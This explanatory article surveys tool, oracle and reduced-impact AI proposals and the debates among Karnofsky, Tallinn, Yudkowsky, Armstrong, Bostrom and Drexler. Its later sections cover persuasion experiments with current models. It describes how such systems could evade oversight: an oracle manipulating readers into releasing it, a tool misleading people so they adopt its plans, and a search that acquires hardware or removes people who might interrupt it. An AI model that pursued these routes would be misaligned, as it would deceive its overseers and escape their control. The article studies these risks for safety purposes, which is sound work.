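# Tool AI, oracle AI and reduced-impact AI: safety designs that rely on a human in the loop

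## Three designs and the human's place in each

Tool AI, oracle AI and reduced-impact AI are proposals for making a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system safe by limiting what it does. A tool AI works out which plan is best and shows it to a person instead of carrying it out. An oracle AI can only answer questions. A reduced-impact AI, also called low-impact AI, pursues a goal but is penalized for changing the world. Much of the founding debate took place between 2011 and 2015 and concerned systems far more capable than any that existed at the time.

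All of these designs keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who reads, judges or approves a system's output before it affects the world. The overseer is the person or group in this role.

### The badly specified goal

The proposals respond to a worry about agents, which in this literature are systems that choose actions to reach a goal and carry them out themselves. Writers usually describe the goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The system tries to make that number as large as possible and ignores anything the rule leaves out.

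*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI with the goal "cure this person's cancer". A weak system would probably look for compounds that attack cancer cells and spare the rest, as its makers intended. A powerful system could also kill the patient and destroy every cell in her body, which would satisfy the goal as written.

Adding conditions, such as killing nobody, imprisoning nobody and causing no loss of happiness or liberty, is the obvious repair, but the list has to grow with the system's power because a more powerful system can affect more things. Nobody knows how to write down all that people value in a form that a machine could follow. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that even the best team could do it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he imagined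 a team with a formal argument that its utility function was safe, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if the team then switched the system on. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but he reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and this plan would get none until it was too late to use it.

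The three designs try to make AI safe without a complete list of what its goal should include. Tool AI and oracle AI leave action to people, so that a person can catch what the goal left out. Reduced-impact AI keeps the system's effects small, so that a mistake in the goal does less damage. Designers can add boxing to any of the three, confining the system so that it can affect the outside world only through a chosen output channel, such as text on a screen.

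### One request, three outputs

Suppose a hospital asks each system to "find a treatment for this disease". An agent without special limits might order chemicals, hire a laboratory and start treating patients.

A tool AI would score the candidate treatment plans and display the best one, along with the results it predicts at each stage and the alternatives that came close. It would not carry out the plan. The hospital could adopt it, change the requirements and ask again, or reject it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user.

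For an oracle AI, the hospital would first have to turn its request into a question, such as "Which compound would cure this disease?" The oracle would answer with the name or structure of a compound. This answer may look just like the tool's report, and the supposed difference lies inside the machine. Many writers picture the oracle as an agent that has a utility function but can only answer questions, so they have to ask what makes one answer score higher than another. Karnofsky held that a tool has no such function driving it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, the research charity that Karnofsky was criticising, did not accept that this made tools a separate category. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) treats Karnofsky's tool as another oracle, a "planning Oracle".

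A reduced-impact AI may act on its own. To treat a single patient, it would destroy a few cancer cells and otherwise leave the world much as it would have been without the system. Curing a whole disease is harder, because a cure that reaches millions of people is a large change, and under a strict penalty on impact the system would do better by doing nothing. One way around this is to exempt a message from the penalty. The system can then send the hospital a description of a treatment, while the penalty blocks its other routes of influence. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel", because the penalty doesn't make the message itself safe. Somebody still has to read and judge the message, much as they would with an oracle.

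| Design | What comes out | What the person must do | Promised benefit | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | The best-scoring treatment plan, with predicted results and alternatives | Study the plan, revise the request, adopt or discard the plan, carry it out | Nothing happens in the world without a human decision | Understands the display well enough to spot a bad plan, and has decent aims |
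| Oracle AI | An answer, such as the structure of a compound | Put the right question, test the answer, decide whether to use it | Only one channel of influence to guard | Can judge an answer from a source that knows more than any human expert |
| Reduced-impact AI | A small intervention, or a message exempt from the penalty | Define what counts as change, set the strength of the penalty, judge any exempt message | Harm stays small even under a badly specified goal | Can say in advance how much change is acceptable, and can judge the message |

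### Four jobs

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several jobs, including choosing the question, checking the output, approving it and carrying it out. In the hospital, different people would probably do these jobs. A specialist would write the request, a pharmacologist would check the compound, an ethics committee would approve a trial and nurses would give the drug.

People choose the question in all three designs, and a mistake in the question affects everything that follows. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which a patient asks how to get rid of a disease most cheaply. The system reports that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient believes it and commits suicide. The prediction has come true and the disease is gone at no cost, which meets the request because its wording didn't require the patient to live. The user's motives also matter. In an email exchange with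 the programmer Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky granted that his design would be dangerous with a greedy or malicious user, but he thought it safe with a well-meaning one, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks and balances (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Checking means finding out whether the answer is true, or whether the plan will do what the display predicts. Yudkowsky's example is a DNA sequence that, according to the system, produces a protein that cures cancer. If the doctors ask why, they may get an explanation that no human can verify. He compares such an explanation to the full reason for a pawn move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which is a search tree of billions of possible continuations. The comparison is fair for explanations, but a laboratory can also check the answer by making the protein and testing it. Testing suits a drug, because doctors can begin with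 cells in a dish and stop a trial early, but it is much less suited to a plan whose effects arrive all at once or only after decades.

Approval is a yes-or-no decision, and it does not always follow from checking. A committee may approve a compound that nobody has properly examined, because the last twenty worked. It may also refuse one that every test supports, because the treatment costs too much or the patients do not want it. Such a refusal draws on information the system may not have had about what the people concerned care about.

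The tool and oracle designs also leave people to carry out the plan. People act slowly, which gives them time to reconsider, but they are also easy to replace. Tallinn pointed out that a short "master" program could repeatedly query Karnofsky's predictor and act on the results with no person involved, and he asked whether Karnofsky agreed that this would be trivial to add. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", adding that a program that can only send packets of data might achieve less than a well-funded human being. A reduced-impact system that acts for itself does not need people for this fourth job. Most of the human work comes before the system starts, when people decide what the penalty measures and how heavily to weight it.

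### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead sorts very capable systems into four "castes". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a guide for an online reading group on the book, summarises the first three. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, such as a hospital's instruction to treat certain patients, and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives; with a standing mandate to improve health, it would choose which diseases to work on. Bostrom's fourth caste, the tool, is a system whose makers did not design it to pursue goals.

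Reduced-impact AI is not a separate caste. The penalty restricts what a system aims at, whatever form its output takes, so a designer could in principle apply it to an oracle, a genie or even a sovereign. Bostrom discusses such limits in chapter 9 of the book, under the name "domesticity".

Grace suggests that the castes reflect both how far a system acts on a set of preferences and how much say people keep in what it does. These mostly trade off, because the less a machine directs itself, the more its user must direct it. She allows for exceptions, such as a program that reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books without steering towards any particular result.

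Bostrom warned against relying too heavily on the labels. Each caste can more or less imitate the others, so they do not differ in ultimate capability. If a hospital's staff follow every instruction an oracle gives, the oracle and the staff together are in effect a slow genie. The castes are also harder to rank by safety than they appear. Although an oracle seems safer than a genie, it may give great power to whoever asks the questions, and that person can misuse it even when it works perfectly.

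### Where the ideas came from

The name "oracle AI" goes back to Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the internet forum that hosted much of the argument. Tool AI took shape in May 2011, when Karnofsky asked Tallinn why a computer that could calculate the consequences of different actions should not simply report them. Within a week he was comparing such a system to Google Maps. On 25 May Tallinn replied with the division into oracles, genies and sovereigns from Bostrom's then unpublished book, and the next day Karnofsky wrote that he thought of his own design as a form of oracle. A year later he had changed his mind, and his essay of 11 May 2012 on LessWrong presents the tool as importantly different from an oracle. Yudkowsky replied within months.

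Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, the main early paper on controlling an oracle. Armstrong was also working on reduced impact, and in an early post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he asked for help making the idea exact. He observed that a superintelligent system with an ordinary goal has no notion of a small effect. In his example, if the system is going to tile the universe with little smiley faces, it hardly matters who the next American president is. His 2015 paper with Benjamin Levinstein gave the approach its general form.

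### What approval adds

Human approval works as a filter, and how much it reduces risk depends on the share of harmful suggestions the overseer rejects. Suppose one suggestion in 100 is harmful, and the overseer rejects half of the harmful ones and none of the good ones. About one in 200 of the approved suggestions will then be harmful, which is half the original rate. But if the system selects its suggestions partly by predicting what this overseer will accept, the harmful ones it submits will tend to be those the overseer is least likely to reject, and the share rejected may fall well below half.

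A system with no such tendency can still defeat the filter. Bostrom mentions that a genie or a sovereign might offer a preview of what it is about to do. Grace imagines a genie that tries hard to explain itself but is slightly wrong about what its user values. The future is too large to describe in full, so the genie must summarise, and it will not recognise that the detail that ruins the outcome belongs in the summary. She concludes that a preview helps in intermediate cases, where the system has recognised that some feature of the plan might bother people but is unsure whether it would.

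Yudkowsky raised the underlying question in 2012, when he wrote that the decision to build a planning oracle belongs with someone who understands technically "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He had thought a good deal about what people gain, and how much, when one of them approves an AI's suggestion, but by his own account he had not made much progress on saying it precisely.

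## Tool AI: a planner that reports its plan instead of carrying it out

In the emails that make up most of Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), Karnofsky used the example of arithmetic to defend the idea of a computer that only reports its predictions. Once people knew how to make machines do arithmetic, machines surpassed them at it almost immediately, without having to rewrite their own code. He thought that a good enough understanding of how to turn data into predictions could bring a similar jump.

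### The procedure

Tallinn suggested that such a system would need some mechanism to keep it from improving itself. Karnofsky answered on 13 May 2011 with a two-line program. The first line calls a function that takes some data and a hypothetical action and returns a prediction, and the second prints the prediction. Five days later he sent the fuller version below.

1. The program reads the user's request and builds a utility function *U* from it.
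2. It takes one action *a* from a fixed list of possible actions and predicts the outcome, *P(a, D)*, where *D* is a fixed set of data.
3. It scores that outcome with *U*.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the program keeps the action and its score. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has tried every action on the list.
5. It reports the action it has kept.

The first four steps find the action *a\** that maximizes *U(P(a, D))*. An agent can run the same four steps, and differs from a tool only in the last line, where the tool displays *a\** and the agent carries it out.

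The last step is more than a print command, because it has to show what the program predicts under different assumptions and at different times. He thought the prediction function was the only one in the procedure that had to do something existing people and computers could not. He expected engineers to build it by copying the way people predict and running the copy on better hardware.

In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky argued more generally that programmers can choose a harmless next step, such as reporting the result, wherever they can separate calculating the best action from what the software does afterwards. He believed that most or all modern software allows this. For example, IBM's question-answering computer Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its leading candidates with a score beside each.

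### Why a tool might be safe

Step 1 builds a utility function, but Karnofsky said that this function does not drive the tool. The tool uses it to rank hypothetical outcomes, and no instruction in the program tells it to bring about the highest-ranked one. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. The program might misread a request and rank the wrong plan first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception in how it displayed the results.

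He contrasted tools with oracles on the same basis. The oracles he had read about were agents whose keepers had to hold them in a box by force because their aims might conflict with the keepers' own, whereas a tool has no aims that confinement could frustrate.

The other advantage Karnofsky claimed was that engineers could inspect the tool's reasoning and predictions, and so test a utility function before putting it into an agent. They would run the program, study the policy it recommended, and adjust the function until the policy looked safe. They would then carry out the policy by separate means and repeat the cycle, automating more of the process only after a long run of good results. Each cycle would give them feedback, and Karnofsky was so pessimistic about switching on an agent with a supposedly perfect goal because that approach lacked it.

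Karnofsky also answered two objections in advance. The first was that a program may need to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is already a kind of action. His tool takes its data as given, and if more would help, it can put "collect more data" in its report and explain why. The second was that very capable AI would probably come from a program that rewrites itself and so becomes an agent. He replied that engineers could run a self-improvement process for a fixed number of rounds, after which it would stop and yield a new tool.

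### Four unexplained components

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* breaks the procedure into four components: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, searching for plans and explaining the result. Yudkowsky called these components "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work. He objected that an English phrase such as "show the user a plan" hides most of the difficulty, and that making a tool safe would take nearly the same skills as making an agent safe. He did not claim that a tool was the wrong thing to build.

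Karnofsky assumed that a program could understand requests about as well as a person. But a person who hears "get my grandmother out of the burning house" fills in much that the sentence leaves out. Yudkowsky imagined two rescue plans, one of which destroys the grandmother's music collection. A program that has no information that anyone values the music will score the plans equally.

The world model came up in the comments below the reply, where Karnofsky proposed AIXI as a test case and suggested printing its chosen policy instead of letting it act. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its next sensory input by adding up the predictions of an enormous set of programs. One program may represent the universe as atoms and another as a grid of cells, and the user doesn't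 know what any given representation refers to. The designer can set AIXI to maximise some function of its inputs, such as a reward signal, but has no way to make it maximise a real patient's health. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also works from limited inputs and doesn't think as he does, yet its predictions about roads are good. Yudkowsky agreed that not every system has AIXI's problems, and said he had only wanted to show that this particular equation did not do what Karnofsky hoped.

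Yudkowsky pointed out that step 4, the search for plans, is impossible as written because no computer can try every action. Route planners also use search shortcuts instead of trying every route, and some of the faster methods guarantee only that the chosen route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest route's length. His other example was Rubik's Cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can yet compute the shortest solution for every position, even though checking any single solution is easy.

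So the plan a tool reports will depend partly on the utility function and partly on which plans its search finds easily. The example also counts against Karnofsky's picture of a copied human predictor on faster hardware. An unaided human brain can't produce a 20-move solution. People found one by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new programs, so a tool that plans better than people would probably have to do research and write programs too.

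The human in the loop depends most on the explanation. Someone who read Deep Blue's entire search tree would still have to trust the ratings at the ends of its branches, which come from a formula tuned on millions of games. Doctors who receive the cancer protein must also trust the tool until they have tested it. Yudkowsky expected that after taking a dozen answers on faith, users would demand a plan they could understand. The program would then have to choose its explanation by the effect on the reader, and somebody would have to decide which effect counts as success.

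### What counts as a good report

The program could choose its report for accuracy, picking the one that leaves the user with the truest beliefs about what will happen. Yudkowsky criticises this criterion with an example adapted from the LessWrong commenter Viliam Bur, in which a patient is told that death is certain. The program gives the report's reliability as 99.999 per cent, and the prediction comes true when the patient dies by suicide. Suppose that an honest report would have given a 60 per cent chance of recovery. Whether or not the patient then recovered, the patient's expectation would have been some distance from the result. The fatal report does better on accuracy alone because it helps to cause the death it predicts.

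Designers could instead reward the program for good outcomes, but then a false report can score highest. If a patient is afraid of surgery, for example, the program might do best by describing a dangerous operation as routine, provided that the patient agrees to it and lives longer. The falsehood would be harmless only if the program's measure of a good outcome were complete. But designers show the plan to a person because they don't trust that measure to be complete, and a person who has been misled about the plan can't correct it.

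The third possibility, the user's satisfaction, is worse. Yudkowsky observed that scoring reports by how happy the human ends up favors reports that persuade the human to take drugs. A milder example would be a report that leaves out bad news because hospital committees prefer not to hear it.

Combining the criteria helps a little. A rule that requires both true beliefs and a living patient excludes the fatal report, but only because someone thought to include the patient's survival. The problem of an incomplete list of values therefore recurs in the part of the program that writes the report.

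To avoid optimising the report for any goal, Karnofsky proposed a version of AIXI in which a fixed procedure, with no utility function, would convert the policy into readable form and answer questions about it. Yudkowsky doubted that this could work for a planner whose methods are alien to people. Putting a thought into words seems to require some reasoning about how the reader will interpret them, and each plan has so many consequences that the program must leave out nearly all of them. He allowed that a superhuman planner with thoughts people could read was "not unthinkable", but thought it would at the least be hard to build.

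Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both argued from existing software. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms and gave no intelligible reason for its recommendations. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good interfaces for finding out why it made them, but neither man produced evidence. Google Maps seems a weak precedent for a general planner, because its designers knew in advance that drivers care about time and distance and so could fix the display once. Nobody has a comparable list for a plan to cure a disease or reform a health service. Yudkowsky, however, was also counting on some of the transparency that Karnofsky took for granted. His own plans for safe AI called for keeping parts of the system understandable to its programmers, which he guessed might account for 30 per cent of the total trouble.

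### Plans scored as carried out, and plans scored as shown

Stuart Armstrong made a different criticism of the proposal in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagined asking a tool to prevent human suffering. The top plan would be a long series of innocent-looking steps, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, rather than an explicit proposal to "kill all humans" that anyone would reject. The overseer would depend on the tool's summary to learn where the steps led. People couldn't improve the summaries by comparing several and picking the best, because they wouldn't know what was being summarised. Armstrong thought that training the tool on small problems with known answers and making spot checks would be better than nothing, but a weak safeguard for plans that affect the whole future.

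He also argued that a tool would favour plans that people never want to interrupt, or want to interrupt only when it is too late. If the plan were to kill named people one after another, an agent might simply begin, but people following a tool's instructions would grow suspicious after the second death and give up. The plan would then fail to reach its goal, so the tool would rank it low.

Whether this follows depends on how we read step 2. The program might predict what happens if people carry out the plan, or what happens if it shows them the plan. For example, suppose plan A is worth 10 if carried out, plan B is worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that people would adopt A half the time if shown it, and B 95 per cent of the time.

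| | Value if carried out | Chance of adoption | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Plan B | 6 | 95% | 5.7 |

A tool that scores each plan by what would happen if people carried it out ranks A first. A tool that scores each plan by what would happen if it were shown to people ranks B first, and anything that makes them more likely to adopt a plan raises its score, including a misleading summary. Armstrong's argument about unstoppable plans applies to the second kind of tool. The first kind assumes that people will follow the plan to the end, so a plan doesn't score higher for resisting interruption. This tool would display the murderous plan openly, and the overseer would reject it.

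Karnofsky's procedure looks like the first kind, but he didn't spell it out. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post that reprinted this part of the essay, noticed the gap and added that the prediction function may treat the adoption of a plan as evidence about the world. For example, if a hospital adopts a drug only after a successful trial, then adoption is a sign that the drug works, and a tool that reasons from this sign will overrate every drug on its list. To avoid this, the tool must calculate what would happen if people adopted the plan for no particular reason, which is harder to define.

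Even a well-defined rule of the first kind doesn't answer one of Armstrong's points. A tool ranks plans by how well they would work, and a very capable AI would help with almost any goal, so "Build an agent to do this" may rank near the top. So may plans that bring people back to the tool for advice at every stage. The tool doesn't need an urge to escape to rank such plans highly, since they really are efficient. The overseer has to recognise and reject them.

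### What can go wrong before the report

A person can reject a bad plan only after seeing it, and Tallinn worried about what the system might do before then. When Karnofsky asked which function in his program worried Tallinn, Tallinn named the prediction function. He later called it "a rug" under which Karnofsky had swept all the potential problems. Tallinn suggested that anybody who believes they have designed a safe oracle should ask what it would do with an extremely hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The system has powerful parts that work towards an answer, and it may know physics better than its makers, so the designer has to explain what would stop it from turning the whole planet into computing hardware to finish the job.

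Karnofsky thought this misdescribed a calculation. People estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and a computer that applies a formula to fixed data does the same. He couldn't see how this would interfere with the world.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued more generally that a strong enough search for plans can be dangerous even inside a tool. The search may return a plan that satisfies the written criterion in a way nobody intended, though an attentive overseer has some chance of catching that in the report. But a sophisticated search also has to decide where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. It might raise its chance of success by acquiring more computers or removing people who might interrupt it. If the program can act on such a plan during the search, the harm comes before there is a report to read. Yudkowsky had made a related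 point some years earlier, in an essay that Karnofsky quotes, writing that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found this vague and said it ignored modern software, which performs demanding searches without becoming an agent.

His answer seems right for a program that runs a fixed calculation on a fixed machine. It is less convincing for a program that writes and runs new programs as part of its search, and the Rubik's Cube example suggests a superhuman planner would need to do this. Engineers could box such a planner by cutting it off from networks and limiting its hardware, but it would then differ much less from an oracle.

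Tallinn argued that either the tool was safe only because it fell well short of people in some crucial skill, such as programming or predicting human behaviour, or it was really an oracle and looked safe because everybody pictured it planning routes. Karnofsky accepted neither description. He didn't regard his system as necessarily narrow, but he thought that improving on the human method of prediction might take long trial and error in the real world, as it had for evolution, however clever the system was. He also argued that if the tool could improve itself, its owner could decide not to ask it to.

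By the end of June 2011, Tallinn had asked Karnofsky how likely it was, barring some other catastrophe, that the first AI to match humans in general ability would be a tool AI, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn took Karnofsky's figure to be above 99 per cent, which Karnofsky said was not exactly his position but might be close enough for their purposes. Tallinn's own figure was below 10 per cent, because so many conditions all had to hold, and probably below 1 per cent once he weighed the other evidence.

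### Did the reply miss the point?

Some LessWrong readers thought Yudkowsky had answered a proposal Karnofsky never made. One took the tool to be a decision support system, which uses a small model of one part of the world, simple enough for people to check, and complained that Yudkowsky's reply was still about agents. Much useful software is decision support of this kind, but Karnofsky had told Tallinn that the tool he had in mind was not necessarily narrow.

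A better defence appeared in the discussion of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, where a commenter pointed out that Karnofsky's main claim was that tools are safer, chiefly because people get feedback from them. Karnofsky may also have believed that tools are easier to build, but his argument doesn't depend on it. On this reading, much of what Yudkowsky wrote about the difficulty of planning is irrelevant, since an agent needs the same planner. The objections about the report still apply, because only a tool has to explain its plan to people.

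Commenters on Armstrong's post objected that he had assumed the machine would be opaque. One gave the example of a spam filter, whose individual settings mean little to a person even though engineers know how the method works and what to adjust. Another replied that almost everything more powerful than that kind of filter was also harder to understand.

Karnofsky's claim about software in general held up less well. He had called the tool the "default picture" of how very capable AI would work, and *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) identifies this as a relatively concrete prediction. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the programs that interact with them and overlook the rest. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without waiting for a person's approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. In each case, the delay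 and effort of asking a person would outweigh the benefit.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

In 2012, Karnofsky wondered why so few AI experts shared the Singularity Institute's worries. His best guess was that they had good reasons which they hadn't bothered to publish. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, recalls that the distinction between tools and agents had seemed a strong candidate for such a reason. But after *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researcher use the distinction to argue against the book, which made him less sure that the distinction mattered at all.

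He gave his technical reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which he wrote while helping to lead that grant-making organisation. They concern two methods that were attracting growing excitement: deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. He wrote that with reinforcement learning, it may be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its output. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

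These doubts affect different parts of the original proposal. The procedure requires a calculation that programmers can separate from the action that follows, and a system that learns by acting may not contain one. People must also be able to inspect the system's reasoning for the safety case to hold. Karnofsky said he now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible, but he did not abandon it altogether and was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

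### Many bounded services instead of one planner

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler also avoids relying on a single acting agent, but he replaces the single planner with "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task. He gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. One service develops new services, so the collection as a whole can learn to do anything a general agent could. It may produce agents, but it does not need one at its centre.

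In the hospital, this would mean that one service proposes compounds, another predicts their side effects and a third designs the trial. Drexler treats engineering design as a planning job that divides into subtasks, none of which looks much like an agent's work. People choose among the results, and he thinks their oversight adds value rather than delay. He says people can guide and monitor AI research from outside the main loop, so the basic research can move quickly without their direct involvement.

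Drexler answers both of Karnofsky's later doubts. He accepts that deep learning may well stay opaque, but argues that developers can still limit what a system can do by controlling what goes into it and what resources it has. He also argues that reinforcement learning can produce a skilled component for a bounded task without producing a general agent. If he is right, overseers can inspect the boundaries between machines instead of the reasoning inside them. They then don't have to follow the billions of branches in a search tree, but someone still has to draw the boundaries well and notice when they fail.

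Drexler agrees that a system optimised for results will tend to manipulate its clients' decisions. He proposes the first scoring rule from the example above, which scores each plan by its results given that the client carries it out. The system then has no incentive to influence whether the client does so, and it can list several options with the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each. This is the clearest reply in this literature to the fear that a tool must learn to persuade people to accept its plans.

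Drexler raises several objections to his own proposal. The services could help people build dangerous agents, and they could give people with bad intentions more power. He also writes that the conditions under which a large collection of services avoids agent-like behaviour need further study. This is a serious gap, because the safety of each service is little evidence of how the services will behave together, when one's output sets the next one's task. Armstrong thinks agents are much more useful for plans involving research and experiment, which contradicts Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the economic case for Armstrong's side.

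Drexler also concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing", even though good advice doesn't have to be. The developers of a planning service can avoid rewarding persuasion by scoring every plan as if it will be carried out. But if hospitals renew their contracts with the service their doctors find most convincing, competition will still favour persuasive services.

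## Oracle AI: a system whose only action is its answer

Unlike Karnofsky in his tool AI proposal, oracle designers assume that the machine may have its own aims, possibly bad ones, and try to ensure that it can pursue them only through its answers. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe an oracle confined to a limited, known piece of hardware. Its operators can switch it off and reset it to an earlier state. It learns about the world from a read-only store, which the operators can add or remove but the oracle cannot alter.

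In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong suggests that the hardware could sit in a concrete bunker, inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, with explosives around it that a gatekeeper could set off. The oracle should have no limbs and little or no control over anything with moving parts. He prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones, because a very capable system might find a flaw in an advanced electronic lock but could not physically break through a wall.

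Armstrong argues that a box alone could not make a superintelligent system safe, since the system might talk or trick its way out. He still thinks the box is worth building because it removes physical escape routes, including any that would begin with the machine controlling a factory, and because operators can add other precautions.

### What counts as an accurate answer

Armstrong also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe agent. Libertarians, communists and environmentalists would disagree about what makes an autonomous AI safe, because each would want it to carry their own values. They could agree on a safe oracle, which would only need to stay in its box and answer questions accurately. Human values take a lot of description, so he roughly estimates that a safe agent is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle.

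In the estimate, "accurately" counts as a short instruction, but it is hard to spell out. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will help a patient. "It will or it won't" is strictly true but useless. A complete account of what the drug does to every cell would also be true, but nobody could read it. "It halves the risk of a stroke" is useful but not strictly true, because the effect varies with the dose and the patient.

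Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore distinguish strict truth from informative accuracy. An informatively accurate answer may simplify, as long as it gives the reader roughly the right picture. But somebody has to define "roughly right", and the definition depends on which errors matter to the reader. A summary that omits a small risk to fertility may be good enough for an 80-year-old man but badly misleading for a 25-year-old woman. So the oracle needs some of the values that Armstrong hoped to leave out of it, just as the tool's report did. The problem almost disappears for questions with a single numerical answer, such as the boiling point of a compound.

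### The reader as the way out

Even a perfectly boxed oracle needs an output channel, because an oracle that nobody can read is useless. Its answers change what readers believe and may change what they do. The oracle can therefore affect the world through its readers, and stronger containment cannot prevent this.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turns this worry into a simple decision model. In the start state, someone has just asked a question, and the oracle picks one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Most outputs end the session and earn a reward that depends on the answer. Output e is a message that eventually leads people to release the oracle, which earns the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward will pick e, whatever the question and however good its honest answer would have been.

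The conclusion follows directly from two assumptions, so any dispute must be about them. The first is that release is worth more than the best honest answer. This is plausible if the reward is a number recorded by a machine outside the box, because a system that controlled the machine could give itself the maximum reward on every question. It is less plausible for a system that learned only to predict and pursues no reward, which a later section discusses. The second assumption is that e exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people. They deliberately assume the worst, because a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should, they reason, also be safe with a weaker one.

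Their model treats e as certain to succeed, but suppose it can fail, and the oracle expects a reward of 0.9 from an honest answer, 1 from release and 0 from a failed attempt. It will attempt release only if it puts the chance of success above 90 per cent, so vigilant overseers can deter it by lowering that chance. But it may also find a correct answer that makes its release more likely later. An overseer who checks only whether answers are true will never reject that answer, and the oracle still earns 0.9 if release doesn't follow, so it will prefer that answer to other correct ones even if the chance of release is tiny.

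### How persuasive current systems are

The model does not specify how far text can change a reader's mind. In informal role-plays, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded several of the people guarding him to let him out. Controlled experiments with current systems provide better evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table gives the results in percentage points.

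| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Conditions favoured the debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

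Slowing the AI down made much more difference. It normally sent about 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of such claims closely predicted the change in opinion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the other party had made things up, so an overseer can't rely on intuition to tell when an answer is false.

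The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again months later, the AI's effect on opinions among those who answered had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

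*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that conversations with AI models shifted people's views by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for videos of human advocates. The comparison favours the models because the videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds and could not respond to the viewer. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), models with greater general ability were better at changing people's views on nine controversial topics. If that pattern holds, a future oracle would be more persuasive than any system in these experiments.

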